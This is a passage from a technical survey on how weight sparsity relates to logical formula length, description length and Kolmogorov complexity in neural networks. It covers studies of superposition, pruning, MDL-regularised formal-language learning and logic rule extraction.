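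For (A and B and not C) or (C and D), the first hidden neuron has weights 1, 1 and −1, the second has weights 1 and 1, and both have a threshold of 2. The two output weights bring the total to seven. In general, a DNF with *t* terms gives *t* hidden neurons, and the number of weights is the number of literals plus *t*.

A sparse network need not have a short DNF, because a neuron can compute more than an AND. Mingard's thesis studies a network with one hidden layer whose neurons can only compute ANDs. The hidden weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron's bias must equal 1 minus the number of +1 weights entering it, so training cannot set it separately. The output neuron computes an OR of the hidden neurons, or the negation of that OR. For example, a hidden neuron with ten weights of +1 must have a bias of −9, so it computes an AND. It would need a bias of −4 to compute "at least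 5 of 10".

Each hidden neuron is now one term, and each nonzero hidden weight is one literal. The smallest number of nonzero hidden weights that can produce a function is therefore the number of literals in the shortest DNF of that function or its negation. Each nonzero hidden weight is 1 or −1, so its absolute value and its square are both 1. The L0, L1 and L2 penalties on these weights are therefore equal, and each penalises the length of the formula. "At least 5 of 10" now needs 1,260 hidden weights, compared with 10 in an ordinary threshold neuron.

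Mingard tested the effect of the penalty on functions of seven inputs, training on some of the 128 possible input combinations and testing on the rest. Gradient descent cannot train weights limited to three values, so he mainly used a random search that usually accepts a change if it lowers the error or the penalty. One target was the parity of four of the seven inputs, whose shortest DNF has eight terms. With the penalty, the search found exactly those eight terms and got every test answer right. Without the penalty, it moved towards a sparse solution but did not find the exact formula.

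The penalty did not help with the most complex functions. On the parity of all seven inputs, more training data lowered test accuracy. Mingard explains this using the parity of four inputs. If the training set is the eight rows where the first input is 0, the shortest formula that fits them is the parity of the other three inputs. That formula is wrong on all eight remaining rows, so a search that succeeds in finding the shortest formula still gets the wrong function.

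This is the closest match between weights and formula length in the theory, but it depends on all of those restrictions. The hidden layer also needs at least $2^{n-1}$ neurons to guarantee that the network can express every function of *n* inputs, which is over 100 trillion for 50 inputs. Ordinary networks have adjustable biases, weights of any size and several layers, so their weight penalties don't correspond exactly to formula length.

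### Simple formulas in dense networks

A network with no zero weights can compute a very short formula. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a fully connected network on an OR of eight ANDs, each joining two of sixteen inputs. The construction above computes this formula with eight hidden neurons and 24 weights. The trained network had sixteen hidden neurons and 272 weights, not counting biases.

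The network stored each AND across several neurons. Inputs 3 and 11, which form one AND, both had positive weights into the same six neurons. When both inputs were on, all six neurons became active and pushed the output towards "true". Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different ANDs and shared only two of these neurons, so together they gave a much weaker push. Another neuron with a negative output weight cancelled it. One of the neurons responded to four ANDs, so looking at it alone would not reveal the formula.

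Adler and colleagues could nevertheless read the formula from the first layer of weights. They ignored the signs and paired each input with the input whose weights were most similar. With enough training data, this recovered nearly every formula in full. The method relied on knowing that the formula consisted of pairs, and nobody has such knowledge of a language model in advance. The network also had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so it could have given each AND its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suspect that training did not find this solution because there are far more overlapping ones.

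In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of fan-in from the effect of the total number of weights. The target formula was an OR of eight ANDs, each joining four different inputs. A dense network with eight hidden neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. They then split each neuron in two and divided its inputs between the halves, which gave twice as many neurons with half the fan-in and the same number of nonzero weights. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random and to 99.4% when they kept the inputs of each AND together.

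The dense network was large enough to compute the formula exactly, since eight neurons with four inputs each could do so, but training did not find that solution. Lower fan-in helped by reducing interference. Two ANDs collide fully in a neuron only if all eight of their inputs reach it. When a neuron is randomly split in two, each half has a $1/2^8$ chance of receiving all eight. There are twice as many neurons after the split, so Kong and colleagues expect about 128 times fewer collisions. The 99.4% result required knowing the formula, so the random split is the better guide to problems where the formula is unknown.

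### How many formulas fit in one network

With overlapping codes, a network can also compute many formulas using few neurons. Computing the AND of every pair of *m* inputs with one neuron per pair takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) instead describes a network in which each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and turns on when at least two of them are on. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair gives a good estimate of their AND if few inputs are on at once. The number of neurons then grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$ instead of $m^2$.

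Such results describe what happens as *m* becomes very large. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that one logarithmic factor in a related construction is already about 25 billion for a million inputs. A million inputs have about 500 billion pairs, so the saving could be small or absent in networks of practical size.

When computations share neurons, the network's weights must still hold enough information to specify those computations. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) use a counting argument to prove a lower bound on this information. Suppose we want a network that can compute any chosen list of 1,000 pairwise ANDs of 1,000 inputs, in order. There are about $10^{5698}$ such lists, and each needs its own setting of the weights, so specifying the setting for a typical list takes about 18,900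 bits. In general, *m'* ANDs need parameters totaling on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits, and they give a construction that comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound. The bound also limits how sparse a network that computes many unrelated things can be. A list with a regular pattern, such as the AND of each input with the next one, can take far fewer bits.

These proofs show which weights would work, but training may not find them, and Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over whether it does. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 hidden neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 inputs, and the network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the task had accidentally mixed the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. On the corrected task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that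 a network trained on squared error handled half the inputs and ignored the others. When they instead penalised the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more, the network learned a shared code in which each input used five to seven neurons and each neuron handled ten to twelve inputs.

Reading an AND from a network's activations is not evidence that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that an observer can read every pairwise AND from the activations of suitable random, untrained networks. Showing that a network relies on a particular AND requires an intervention such as ablation.

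### Every efficient computation has a sparse form

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim for low fan-in. In *Position*, they prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. This means that one can build the function from parts that each depend on a small, fixed number of variables, and that the number of parts grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs. A function is efficiently computable if a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute it in a number of steps that is also polynomial.

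The proof converts a Turing machine's computation into a circuit one step at a time. Each step depends only on the machine's current state and a few symbols in its memory, so a few gates with at most three inputs can reproduce it. Connecting the gates for all the steps in order gives a large circuit with low fan-in. Poggio's 2025 paper then replaces each gate with a small group of neurons, which produces a deep, sparsely connected network.

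The theorem applies to any function a dense network computes, because computers run dense networks efficiently. The trained weights can all be nonzero, but Poggio (2026) writes in *A Perspective* that such a function must have a sparse form "even if that structure is not explicit in the trained architecture".

The sparse form can also be larger than the dense original. A neuron that compares the sum of 1,000 equally weighted inputs with a threshold has 1,000 weights. Building it from two-input gates takes roughly 5,000 gates with 10,000 connections, so there is more to read even though each gate has a low fan-in. Compositional sparsity also doesn't distinguish simple functions from complicated ones, since all efficiently computable functions have it.

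Poggio predicts from the theory that, with little retraining, engineers can prune the feed-forward layers of a transformer (the layers that process each position in the text separately) until each neuron keeps only a small number of connections that does not grow with the layer's width. He cites emerging evidence that some language models tolerate up to 99% sparsity without significant loss. The pruning results for LLaMA-2-7B count against this prediction, since the model's perplexity more than tripled at 99% sparsity even after long retraining. They do not contradict the theorem, which guarantees that some sparse network exists. That network may be much deeper than the trained one and have entirely different connections, so deleting weights from the trained network may never produce it.

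Finding the sparse form from examples is a separate problem. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and colleagues that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can use examples of inputs and outputs to learn every function that has a small circuit. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Many particular families of functions are learnable, and the task becomes much easier if the training data include the intermediate results of each part. Poggio adds that, to find a sparse solution, gradient descent often needs a dense network with far more weights than the final function requires.

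## Description length, and tests on tasks with a known simplest solution

Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a model, plus the number needed to write down the data using the model. It measures simplicity and accuracy in the same unit, so unlike formula length, it provides a way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler network.

### Adding up the model and the data

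*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the standard two-part definition, for data $D$ and a model $M$:

$$L(D;M)=L(M)+L(D\mid M).$$

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, chooses the model with the smallest total description length. This total is the length of the model's description plus the length of the data's description for someone who already has the model.

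The second term is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to the data. An outcome with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an outcome with probability 1 takes no bits, and one with probability 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A model that gives heads a probability of 50% is very short, but the tosses then take 1,000 bits. Stating that heads comes up 90% of the time might add 10 bits to the model, but it cuts the tosses to about 469 bits. A model that lists every toss reduces the second term to zero but takes 1,000 bits itself, so the 90% model has the shortest total length.

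For a network that predicts the next symbol in a text, the second term is the cross-entropy, the error that training already minimises. The first term then acts as a penalty. Since both terms are in bits, the penalty strength is 1 and needs no tuning.

A counting argument also suggests that short models should do well on new data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most $2^k$ predictors can have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. A predictor that is wrong 10% of the time has about 2 chances in 100 trillion of getting 300 random examples right by luck. Only about a million predictors fit in 20 bits, so the chance that any predictor this inaccurate gets all 300 right is still about 1 in 50 million. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible predictors, so keeping the chance that low takes roughly 6.6 more examples per bit.

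### From bits to a count of weights

Barth and von Petersenn derive the L0 penalty from the two-part total. To write the weights briefly, one could give common values short codes and rare values long ones. But anyone decoding them would need to know which values are common, and that information needs a code of its own, and so on. The regress ends with a code that assumes nothing and spends the same number of bits on every value. Each nonzero weight then costs a constant $\alpha$:

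$$L(D;M)\approx \alpha\times(\text{number of nonzero weights})+L(D\mid M).$$

This is the total that training with an L0 penalty tries to minimise.

The constant has to cover each weight's position as well as its value. Take a network with 1,000,000 possible connections, of which 1,000 are nonzero, and write each value in 16 bits. The values take 16,000 bits. Listing the positions at about 20 bits each would take 20,000 bits, but the order of the list is irrelevant, and a code that ignores the order saves about 8,500 of them. The exact figure is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose 1,000 positions from 1,000,000:

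$$\log_2\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000}\approx 11{,}400\text{ bits}.$$

| Nonzero weights out of 1,000,000 | Bits for values | Bits for positions | Position bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 11,400 | 11.4 |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 80,800 | 8.1 |
| 100,000 | 1,600,000 | 469,000 | 4.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The sparsest network takes 27,400 bits in total to describe, nearly 600 times fewer than the dense one. By the counting argument above, it would need about 180,000 examples to rule out lucky fits by predictors with a 10% error rate, compared with 105 million for the dense network.

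In the same example, adding one more nonzero weight to the sparsest network lengthens its description by about 26 bits, 16 for the weight's value and 10 for its position. If the weight saves 0.01 bits per training example, it shortens the total description once there are more than 2,600 examples. The best number of weights therefore rises with the amount of data.

L0 is a rough substitute for description length because it ignores patterns. A thousand weights that all equal 1 and lie along the diagonal of a matrix take one line to describe, while a thousand arbitrary values in arbitrary places need all 27,400 bits, yet L0 is 1,000 in both cases. Barth and von Petersenn acknowledge that their penalty misses such regularities. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out a related problem, that the classical theory of description length assumes each function corresponds to a single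 setting of the parameters, which is false for neural networks. A long description of one network is therefore weak evidence that its function is complicated, since other weights with a shorter description may compute the same function.

Training also does not find the smallest total description length exactly. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) proves that, if one of the candidate models is correct, a learner that always stays within a fixed number of bits of the best total has bounded cumulative prediction error. This guarantee does not extend to a learner that only stays within a fixed percentage of the best total. Training with an L0 penalty can stop at a poor local minimum, so it is not guaranteed to stay within either margin.

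Another method, prequential coding, avoids writing down the weights. A sender and a receiver train identical networks on the examples sent so far and use the network's predictions to encode the next example. A network that learns quickly gives a short code, however many weights it has. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra bits this code spends while the network is still learning are an upper bound on one kind of description length for the trained weights. A dense network can therefore have a short description by this measure.

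### Information in the choice of weights

In the sparsest network in the table, 42% of the bits record which weights are nonzero. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, include this information in an effective parameter count. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is

$$p_{\text{eff}} \approx \text{number of nonzero weights} + I(\text{mask};\text{data}).$$

The mask is the pattern of zero and nonzero weights. The second term, the mutual information, is the number of bits of information that the training data provide about the mask. If the mask is picked at random before training, this term is zero, and the sparsest network, with 99.9% zeros, has an effective count of 1,000. If the mask comes from pruning after training on the data, the term can be as high as 11,400, so a network with the same share of zeros can have a count of up to 12,400.

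Kumar and colleagues use this to explain why winning lottery tickets exist but nobody can find them reliably without first training the dense network. Their theorem applies when the training data contain noise and the network fits them more closely than it could without memorising some of that noise. With *n* examples of *d* numbers each, the network's output must then change at least as steeply somewhere as

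$$\text{a constant}\times\sqrt{nd/p_{\text{eff}}}.$$

A network with a low effective count can therefore memorise noise only if its output changes steeply between similar inputs. Raising the count from 1,000 to 12,400 lowers the minimum steepness required by a factor of 3.5.

Mutual information is too hard to calculate except in tiny networks, so they tested the theory indirectly by measuring how much noisy data a sparse network could memorise. Networks pruned by repeatedly training them and deleting weights memorised more than equally sparse networks pruned before training. This held for random labels, noisy pictures of clothing and noisy photographs. The result fits the theory, though other differences between the pruning methods could also contribute. The theorem does not cover large language models that see each piece of text only once, because they do not fit the noise in this way.

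A count of nonzero weights can therefore understate what a pruned network has learned, because some of that information is in which connections remain. Understanding the network requires examining the pattern of connections as well as the values of the weights.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the smallest network

The shortest description of a string of zeros and ones is the shortest program that prints it, and the length of that program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(s)$. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a program that prints the results of a million random coin tosses almost always needs about a million bits. No general procedure can calculate $K(s)$, so researchers use substitutes such as L0.

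Musat (2026), in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that the smallest possible weight penalty is close to this ideal under certain conditions. The network must be looped, meaning that it applies the same block of layers to its own output again and again. It starts from all zeros and prints bits until it halts. Its weights must have fixed precision, so each can take only a limited set of values, such as −1, 0 and 1. If $N(s)$ is the smallest number of nonzero weights in any such network that prints *s*, then

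$$N(s)\le K(s)+c \qquad\text{and}\qquad K(s)\le c'\,N(s)\log_2 N(s)+c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ do not depend on *s*.

For the first inequality, Musat loads a program into a fixed network that can run any program, using one weight per bit, positive for 1 and negative for 0. For the second, Musat turns a network into a program by listing its nonzero weights. Each weight's value takes a constant number of bits, but its position takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. A fixed piece of code then simulates the network from the list.

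The logarithm in the second inequality again comes from the bits needed to record the weights' positions, and no better proof can remove it. One thousand weights of 1 can represent any ordering of 1,000 items, with each weight connecting an item to its place. Specifying one of these orderings takes about 8,500 bits, even though the weights all have the same value.

Without fixed precision the theorem fails, because a single weight could hold any amount of information in its digits while staying below 1. Fixed precision also links the penalties. If every nonzero weight has a size between $\delta$ and $M$, the L1 penalty is between $\delta$ and $M$ times the L0 penalty, and the L2 penalty is between $\delta^2$ and $M^2$ times the L0 penalty. For weights of −1, 0 and 1, as in Mingard's restricted network, all three are equal. For 8-bit whole numbers, nonzero sizes run from 1 to 127, so two networks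 with the same L0 penalty can have L2 penalties that differ by a factor of up to 16,129. In the usual 16-bit format, the largest size is about a trillion times the smallest nonzero size. The theorem still holds, because these factors are constants, but they make it useless for comparing two ordinary trained networks.

Musat describes the result as conceptual at small scales. It concerns the smallest possible network, which gradient descent may not find. It also covers networks that print one string, rather than networks that answer many inputs. A related objective in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives optimal compression for transformers as the available resources grow, but only if training finds the best solution.

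Kolmogorov complexity also differs from logical complexity. A short program can compute the parity of a million bits with a loop that updates one running bit, while a circuit built from two-input XOR gates needs 999,999 gates. Musat contrasts the theorem with a 2025 result by Jacot that is closer to logical complexity. Jacot's result relates a weighted L1 penalty on a network without loops to the number of gates in the smallest binary circuit that approximates the same function.

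### What a small weight can hide

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, use a code in which weights with more digits take more bits. They write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. A numerator or denominator with *b* binary digits takes $2b+1$ bits, because the code gives the number's length before its digits. For +2/5, the sign takes 1 bit, the numerator takes 5 and the denominator takes 7, for a total of 13 bits.

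| Weight | As a fraction | L1 penalty | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 1 | 7 bits |
| 0.4 | 2/5 | 0.4 | 13 bits |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 0.1 | 13 bits |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 0.02234 | 57 bits |

The weight with the longest code has the lowest L1 penalty. In an extreme case, a single weight smaller than 1 could store 100 arbitrary bits in its digits. Its L0 penalty would be 1 and its L1 penalty less than 1, but its code would take roughly 400 bits.

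Lan and colleagues tested the consequences on the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings consist of a's followed by an equal number of b's. They took a small recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and keeps a memory, and set its weights so that it counted the letters. It was correct on every string they tested, up to 1,500 of each letter. The best network they trained by gradient descent first failed at 73 of each letter, just beyond the strings used to choose it. When they varied the correct network's weights, they found nearby incorrect networks with better total scores under L1 and L2, so training could move away from the correct network even if it started there. With description length as the penalty, the correct network had the best score in the region they searched.

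### Six formal languages

Abudy, Well and colleagues extended this test to six languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. Besides aⁿbⁿ, they used aⁿbⁿcⁿ, matched parentheses (Dyck-1), matched parentheses and brackets (Dyck-2), nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a toy fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". They sampled training strings from a known grammar, so they could calculate the lowest error any predictor could achieve. For each language they had a recurrent network that reached this minimum.

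Their experiments started from these correct networks and tested whether training kept them. In the first setting, a genetic algorithm made random changes to a population of networks and kept the ones with better scores. It could change weights and add or remove neurons and connections. Gradient descent could not be used to minimize description length, because a slight change in a weight can abruptly change the length of the fraction that represents it.

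The table gives each resulting network's length in bits, followed by its test gap, the percentage by which its error on test strings exceeded the minimum. In the runs without a penalty, networks could be at most three times as long as the correct network.

| Language | Correct network | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139; 0.1% | 460; 0.2% | 600; 11.4% | 430; 13.0% |
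| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241; 0.0% | 366; 0.1% | 602; 3.2% | 736; 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113; 0.1% | 753; 7.5% | 1,140; 10.7% | 353; 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327; 2.0% | 1,629; 16.1% | 2,248; 21.3% | 1,757; 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431; −0.4% | 1,268; 1.0% | 1,200; 1.4% | 3,004; 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414; 2.0% | 1,215; 12.6% | 1,330; 21.0% | 2,625; 39.4% |

On Dyck-1, the incorrect network found with L1 is 640 bits longer than the correct one but shortens the encoded training data by only 56 bits. Its two-part total is 2,241 bits, against 1,657 for the correct network, so it is clearly worse by description length. But with an L1 penalty of strength 1, it scores 1,514 against the correct network's 1,551, and the lower score is better. The ranking of these two networks would reverse at a strength above about 3, so a stronger penalty might have done better, although a different incorrect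 network could then have scored best.

The aⁿbⁿ result shows the weakness of L1 most directly. The L1 run lowered the sum of absolute weights from 7.00 to 5.46, but the network's description grew from 139 bits to 460.

Minimizing description length did not always keep a perfect solution either. On Dyck-2, it replaced the correct network with one that was 252 bits shorter but needed 9 more bits to encode the training data. This gave a smaller total for the roughly 500 training strings. At that rate, the correct network would have the smaller total only with more than about 14,000 strings. On toy English, the chosen network gave zero probability to something that can occur in a valid string. A short description is therefore the best choice when data is limited, but it can still be wrong.

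Another reason for caution about the Dyck-1 result is that the network came from an earlier search that minimised description length, so it is unsurprising that another such search kept it. Abudy and colleagues built only two of the six correct networks by hand, those for nested sums and toy English. These two are more informative, and neither was close to the simplest solution. For nested sums, the search found a network with less than half the description length that did just as well.

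In the second setting, the genetic algorithm could change weights and biases but not the architecture, which helped the other penalties. On Dyck-1, the L1 network took 259 bits to encode and its test gap fell from 7.5% to 1.1%. Much of the earlier gap therefore came from adding neurons and connections. Every method stayed within 0.2% of the minimum on the two counting languages, but the differences remained large on the harder languages. On Dyck-2, the gap was 0.0% with description length, 2.8% with L1, 11.2% with L2 and 19.5% with no penalty.

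The third setting used gradient descent on the three languages whose correct networks could be trained that way, and did not include description length in the comparison. On Dyck-1, the starting network had a gap of 0.8%, which rose to 1.0% without a penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1. L1 also raised the training error, because the penalty shrank weights that the network needed. In the genetic search, by contrast, the L1 network had fitted the training strings too closely.

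Bit counts can overstate the complexity of a network trained by gradient descent. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, training without a penalty increased the description of the weights from 599 bits to 20,043, yet the test gap rose only from 0.0% to 0.1%. Tiny adjustments to the weights turn simple fractions into long ones with little effect on what the network computes. Rounding the weights before counting bits would give a fairer measure.

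The test strings for Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 had at most ten symbols, although training strings could have up to 200, so these tests provide little evidence about performance on long or deeply nested strings. Abudy and colleagues list only one random seed for the experiments, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

### Learning from a small teacher

Barth and von Petersenn tested L0 on a different kind of task with a known simple solution. They generated data with a small "teacher" network, which had hidden layers of 5 and 8 neurons, and added random noise to its outputs. They then trained a larger "student" network, with two hidden layers of 25 neurons, on 30, 300 or 2,000 examples. The teacher has 58 weights and the student 700, so the student could in principle copy the teacher by setting most of its weights to zero.

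With 30 examples, students with fewer weights had substantially lower error on new data. With 300, the error was lowest at an intermediate size, and with 2,000, larger students did better. Description length predicts this pattern, since extra weights are easier to justify with more data. Relaxed L1, which removes its penalty after selecting the weights, did about as well as the smooth version of L0.

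They also report the total description length of the student, the training data and an equally large test set. The table gives the results for low noise.

| Training examples | Unpruned student (bytes) | Best sparse student (bytes) | Saving (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,111 | 180 | 2,931 |
| 300 | 4,199 | 1,586 | 2,613 |
| 2,000 | 10,860 | 8,600 | 2,260 |

These savings are weaker evidence than the test errors. At 32 bits each, the student's weights and biases take about 3,000 bytes, so removing most of them would produce nearly all of the saving even if predictions didn't improve. The students trained on 30 examples also cannot be copies of the teacher, because its 58 weights alone would take 232 bytes in the same format. Sparse training instead found a function that was simpler than the teacher and predicted well enough.

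The same methods shortened descriptions of real text, for which nobody knows the simplest model. Barth and von Petersenn trained transformers on 300 megabytes of Wikipedia. A dense model with 308 million weights had a total description length of 1,270 megabytes, about four times the size of the text. Sparse training, starting from the same architecture, reduced the total to 61 megabytes. But a dense model with only 4 million weights reached 70 megabytes, so most of the improvement came from having fewer weights, and a smaller part came from selecting which weights to keep during training.

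### Why the two results are compatible

Abudy and colleagues found that weight penalties damaged correct networks, while Barth and von Petersenn found that weight penalties improved predictions. The findings differ partly because the first study compared penalised networks with a perfect solution, and the second compared them with unpenalised networks. Compared with no penalty, L1 also helped in the genetic search, giving a smaller test gap on five of the six languages.

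The penalties also differed. Abudy and colleagues tested L1 and L2, which shrink useful weights, but not L0 or relaxed L1, which largely avoid shrinking them.

The tasks also differ in how much the precision of the weights matters. A student that learns from noisy examples gains little from exact weights, so each nonzero weight holds a similar amount of useful information and counting them is reasonable. The correct networks for the formal languages use a few simple values, while incorrect networks can use precise values to fit chance patterns in the training strings. An L0 penalty would penalize the extra connections in those incorrect networks but not the extra digits in their weights. Together with Musat's theorem, this suggests that the number of nonzero weights tracks description length best when the weights are also coarsely rounded.

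Abudy and colleagues suggest that networks with shorter descriptions could be easier to analyse. Neither study tested this by asking people to read the networks, and a code that removes every redundancy might equally make a network harder to understand.

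## Networks trained to be read as logical rules

Some researchers focus on human readability rather than a count of bits. They train a network so that people can extract a logical formula from it, and they use sparsity to keep the formula short.

### Pruning first, reading afterwards

In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) trained a small network, pruned it, and extracted rules from what remained. One of their test problems sorted people into two groups by a hidden rule about age and salary. For example, people under 40 belonged to group A if they earned between 50,000 and 100,000. The network received nine attributes, coded as 86 binary inputs, and started with more than 350 connections.

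The training penalty combined L2 with a term that levels off for large weights and so acts mainly on small ones. Lu and colleagues then deleted connections too weak to change an answer. An output neuron's S-shaped function has a slope of at most 1/4, so if the weight into a hidden neuron times the weight out of it is 0.4, deleting the incoming connection moves the output by at most 0.1. An output within 0.35 of its target of 0 or 1 therefore stays on the correct side of 0.5. Several deletions can add up to a larger change, so Lu and colleagues retrained the network after each round and stopped when accuracy fell too far.

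Some hidden neurons still have many inputs after pruning. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, trained another small network to reproduce such a neuron's activation values, pruned that network, and repeated the process until every neuron had few inputs. Researchers usually compared the rules extracted from networks with decision trees, which classify by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. Setiono and Liu, in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, found that rules from networks were comparable with those from trees in accuracy, number and length.

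A neuron with few inputs may still not compute a simple logical rule. Leandro (2018), in *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics*, pushed weights towards −1, 0 or 1 during training and then pruned them. The method recovered a six-variable formula exactly from its full truth table of 4,096 rows. But a neuron with weights −1, 1 and 1 and no bias is on when at least two of "not A", B and C are true, which is neither an AND nor an OR. Leandro's simple approximations, such as "C or (B and not A)", are wrong on one of the eight rows of the neuron's truth table.

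### From concepts to a formula

*Logic Explained Networks* describes a family of networks whose inputs are scores from 0 to 1 for concepts that people have already named, such as "hooked bill". If the raw data are photographs, a separate image classifier supplies the scores.

The version with the best balance of results, called a μ network, uses an L1 penalty on the weights leaving the inputs, because L1 can drive weights to zero. Halfway through training, the method computes the L2 norm of the weights leaving each concept. It removes every concept whose norm is less than half the largest, then continues training with the rest.

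To read the finished network, the method runs the data through it and rounds every concept score and every output to 0 or 1. Each combination of concepts that occurs becomes a row in a truth table. Suppose three concepts survive in a network that identifies a species of seabird:

| Hooked bill | Medium size | White throat | Photographs | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
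| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 0 |

In DNF, this table becomes:

(hooked bill and medium size and not white throat) or (hooked bill and not medium size and not white throat).

The two terms differ only in size, so they merge into "hooked bill and not white throat". This reduces six literals to two. In larger tables, the method can also leave out terms that cover very few examples.

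The formula's output can differ from the network's for two reasons. Rounding puts a photograph with a hooked-bill score of 0.55 in the same row as one with a score of 0.95, although the network may classify them differently. The table also lacks three of the eight possible rows. The formula outputs "no" for those rows because no photograph produced a term for them, while the network might output "yes".

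A stricter version, the ψ network, prunes every neuron to the same small number of inputs, extracts a rule from each neuron, and substitutes these rules into each other. A third version, the ReLU network, skips the pruning and finds the concepts that matter for each example separately.

### Making concepts compete

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, replaced the first layer with one that makes concepts compete. For each class, $\gamma_j$ is the sum of the absolute weights leaving concept *j*. The concept's score is

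$$s_j=\exp\Big(\frac{\gamma_j-\gamma_{\max}}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the largest of these sums and $\tau$ controls how fierce the competition is. The strongest concept always scores 1. If the sums are 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5 and $\tau=0.7$, the scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.12. The layer multiplies each concept by its score before passing it on, and the formula includes only concepts that score at least 0.5.

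Dividing the scores by their total gives each concept a share, $\alpha_j$. The training penalty is the entropy of these shares,

$$-\sum_j \alpha_j\log\alpha_j,$$

which is zero when one concept has the entire share and highest when all the shares are equal. If a class really depends on two concepts, the error term keeps both of them in use.

Barbiero and colleagues compared this penalty with L1 on a toy dataset with four inputs and two main targets. Target *y* was the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and target *z* was the OR of $x_3$ and $x_4$. With an ordinary first layer, L1 pruned some connections, but the remaining weights did not show clearly which inputs mattered for which target. With the new layer and L1, $x_3$ still scored about 0.99 for *y*, even though *y* does not depend on it. With the new layer and the entropy penalty, the network identified the relevant inputs and gave the correct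 formulas.

A likely reason is that the scores depend on differences between the sums, and L1 shrinks those differences along with the weights. Halving the three sums in the example above raises the lower scores from 0.75 and 0.12 to 0.87 and 0.34, so the concepts become harder to tell apart.

The test is small, and it used the same penalty strength for L1 and entropy although the two are on different scales. Its data also include only seven of the sixteen input combinations, and $x_3$ is never on together with $x_1$ or $x_2$. The formula "exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and not $x_3$" therefore fits every row as well as the intended formula does, and only a preference for fewer concepts can distinguish them.

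On real data, formulas may be short mainly because of the competition between concepts and the 0.5 cutoff, rather than the entropy penalty. When Barbiero and colleagues varied the penalty's strength by a factor of 1,000 on one benchmark, average formula length stayed between 1.6 and 3.3 literals, with no clear trend.

### Accuracy, length and fidelity

The two papers used the same four tasks: predicting whether intensive-care patients die, identifying electoral democracies, deciding whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and classifying birds into 200 species. Each cell in the table below gives the model's accuracy (%), the number of literals in its formula, and the formula's fidelity (%), or how well its answers match the model's. A Bayesian rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules chosen by statistical methods.

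| Model | Intensive care | Democracies | Even or odd | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.5; 67; 100 | 85.6; 30; 100 | 99.8; 48; 100 | 81.6; 46; 100 |
| Bayesian rule list | 76.4; 58; 100 | 91.2; 146; 100 | 99.8; 1,352; 100 | 90.8; 9; 100 |
| ψ network | 77.2; 21; 52 | 89.8; 5; 70 | 99.8; 97; 66 | 91.9; 16; 77 |
| μ network | 80.0; 16; 88 | 90.4; 9; 95 | 99.8; 81; 99.8 | 92.2; 15; 95 |
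| ReLU network | 80.1; 40; 76 | 92.1; 18; 96 | 99.9; 73; 99.9 | 92.3; 61; 89 |
| Entropy layer | 79.1; 4; 79 | 94.5; 3; 91 | 99.8; 50; 99.6 | 93.0; 4; 99.9 |

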